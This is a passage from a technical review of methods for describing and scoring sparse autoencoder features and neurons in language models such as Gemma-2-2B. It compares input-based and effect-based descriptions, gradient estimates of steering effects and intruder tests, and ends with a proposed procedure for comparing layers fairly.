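They compared several kinds of description on 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions based on the unembedding matrix had the highest Faithfulness, 0.29, compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on activating text. They also had the lowest Clarity, 0.38, compared with 0.57 for the team's own activation-based descriptions. The lead on Faithfulness is uncertain because the activation-based descriptions scored 0.17 on it in another of the team's comparisons. Faithfulness also takes the best result from several steering strengths, so a description unrelated to the feature can score above zero by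 chance.

The study also gives scores for four layers. These scores appear to be for MLP neurons, since the layer 20 figures match the team's results for neurons and not for SAE features.

| Measure (Gemma-2-2B) | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Responsiveness | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
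| Faithfulness | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

The order of the layers also depends on the measure. Layer 20 is best on the three measures of inputs, and layer 25 is best on Faithfulness. Layer 12 is worst on inputs but second on Faithfulness. The Faithfulness scores are all so close to zero that their order means little. Layer 20 may have had an advantage on inputs because the team had tuned its explainer on that layer.

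*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason why activations can't replace a test of effects. In one of its examples, two coordinates of the activation vector always have the same value in the data, and the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first coordinate predicts that the output rises by one for each unit increase in that coordinate, but steering the first coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

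They prove that measurements on ordinary text do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do, because the intervention can move the activations in a direction in which they never vary on that text. A detection score uses only activations and text, so the same limit should apply to it. Activations can still help in choosing features. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, used them to find features that steered well.

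Guo and colleagues estimate the effect from the model's gradient instead. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$ the change that the intervention makes to it, and $F$ the log-probability of the answer, the estimate is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{h})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{h})\right].$$

This method takes one backward pass per prompt. The tests covered one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming the language of a country. In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%.

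Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe fitted to activations did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In a further test with 28 cases, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the activation-based method 3 times and the probe once.

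Descriptions of effects also have limits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most features. A description that fits at one strength may therefore be wrong at another. Someone who wants to remove a feature also needs a description of its inputs, because removal has an effect only on texts where the feature is active, and the input description identifies those texts.

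### Explaining a mechanism

An account of a feature's role in the model has to cover when the feature is active, what it changes and how the two are connected. The best argument for requiring all three is that inputs and effects differed in meaning for most of the features that Liu and colleagues could describe well, so describing only one would usually leave out something important.

However, DAFI's accounts link a feature's inputs to its effects by meaning, without describing the causal path between them, because its instructions forbid the explainer from adding intermediate steps that it has not observed. Suppose that two features activate on cats and promote affectionate words, one by adding directly to the logits and the other through attention in five later layers. Both could get the same account and the same Functional score.

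The score can also be low when the mechanism is real. The layer 0 feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms has well-supported descriptions of both its inputs and its effects, but they have no clear link in meaning. A causal path must still connect them, since steering the feature produces the effect. The Functional score therefore measures how easily a link can be put into words, which may be one reason it favours layer 24.

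A stricter test is to replace features' activations with values predicted from their descriptions and see whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

### Scoring features without a description

Paulo and Belrose propose scoring features without descriptions, so that a badly written description can't lower a feature's score. In their intruder test, a judge sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

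They trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. When they did the task by hand for 56 features, they were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with the strongest examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy for each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84.

The test suits comparisons between layers because the explainer can't bias the results toward one layer, but it needs far more features. With about 14 per layer and a standard deviation of 25 points between features, each layer's average would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. The test also covers only inputs. A version for effects could show four texts generated by steering with one feature and one generated by steering with another, but no such test seems to have been published.

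### A procedure for comparing layers

The problems with existing comparisons suggest a procedure that avoids most of them. This procedure is inferred from the evidence and is not an established standard. No published study seems to follow all of it.

1. Draw the same number of random features from every layer, and report how many each filter removes. Otherwise, the margins of error differ between layers, and a filter may leave mostly simple features in one layer but not in another. For pass rates near 50%, about 190 features per layer give a margin of ±10 points on the difference between two layers, and about 770 give ±5 points.

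2. Report an input score and an output score for each layer, with chance levels and confidence intervals. The order of the layers can reverse between the two scores, and the chance level can differ from layer to layer. One can estimate it by testing each description on a different feature from the same layer. If $S$ is the score and $C$ the chance level, $(S-C)/(1-C)$ puts the layers on a common scale. Two layers that both score 50% would get 0.47 and 0.25 if their chance levels were 5% and 33%.

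3. Steer with a strength that changes the output equally in every layer, and report the effect at ordinary activations as well. The same activation value can have a much larger effect in one layer than in another. The ordinary run shows whether the effect is large enough to matter in normal use.

4. Report direct and total effects separately. VocabProj leaves out the later layers, so a low score in an early layer may only show that the direct effect is a poor guide to the total one.

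5. Put the same effort into revision at every layer. An agent that stops when a description passes works hardest on the weakest layers. In DAFI's run on 250 Gemma features, 145 took no more than two rounds, while 8 reached the limit of ten. Each description should get the same number of rounds, followed by a final test on texts and steering prompts that the agent has not used. Researchers should also develop their prompts on features from all layers, so that none has the advantage that layer 20 may have had in FADE.

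6. Use SAEs of the same design, width and sparsity, and train more than one per layer. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At a fixed width, it rose with the number of active features. Clarity in FADE fell from 0.57 to 0.46 between SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features. Differences this large could pass for an effect of depth. Equal sparsity can still leave one layer's SAE with a larger reconstruction error than another's, so a comparison should report that error too.
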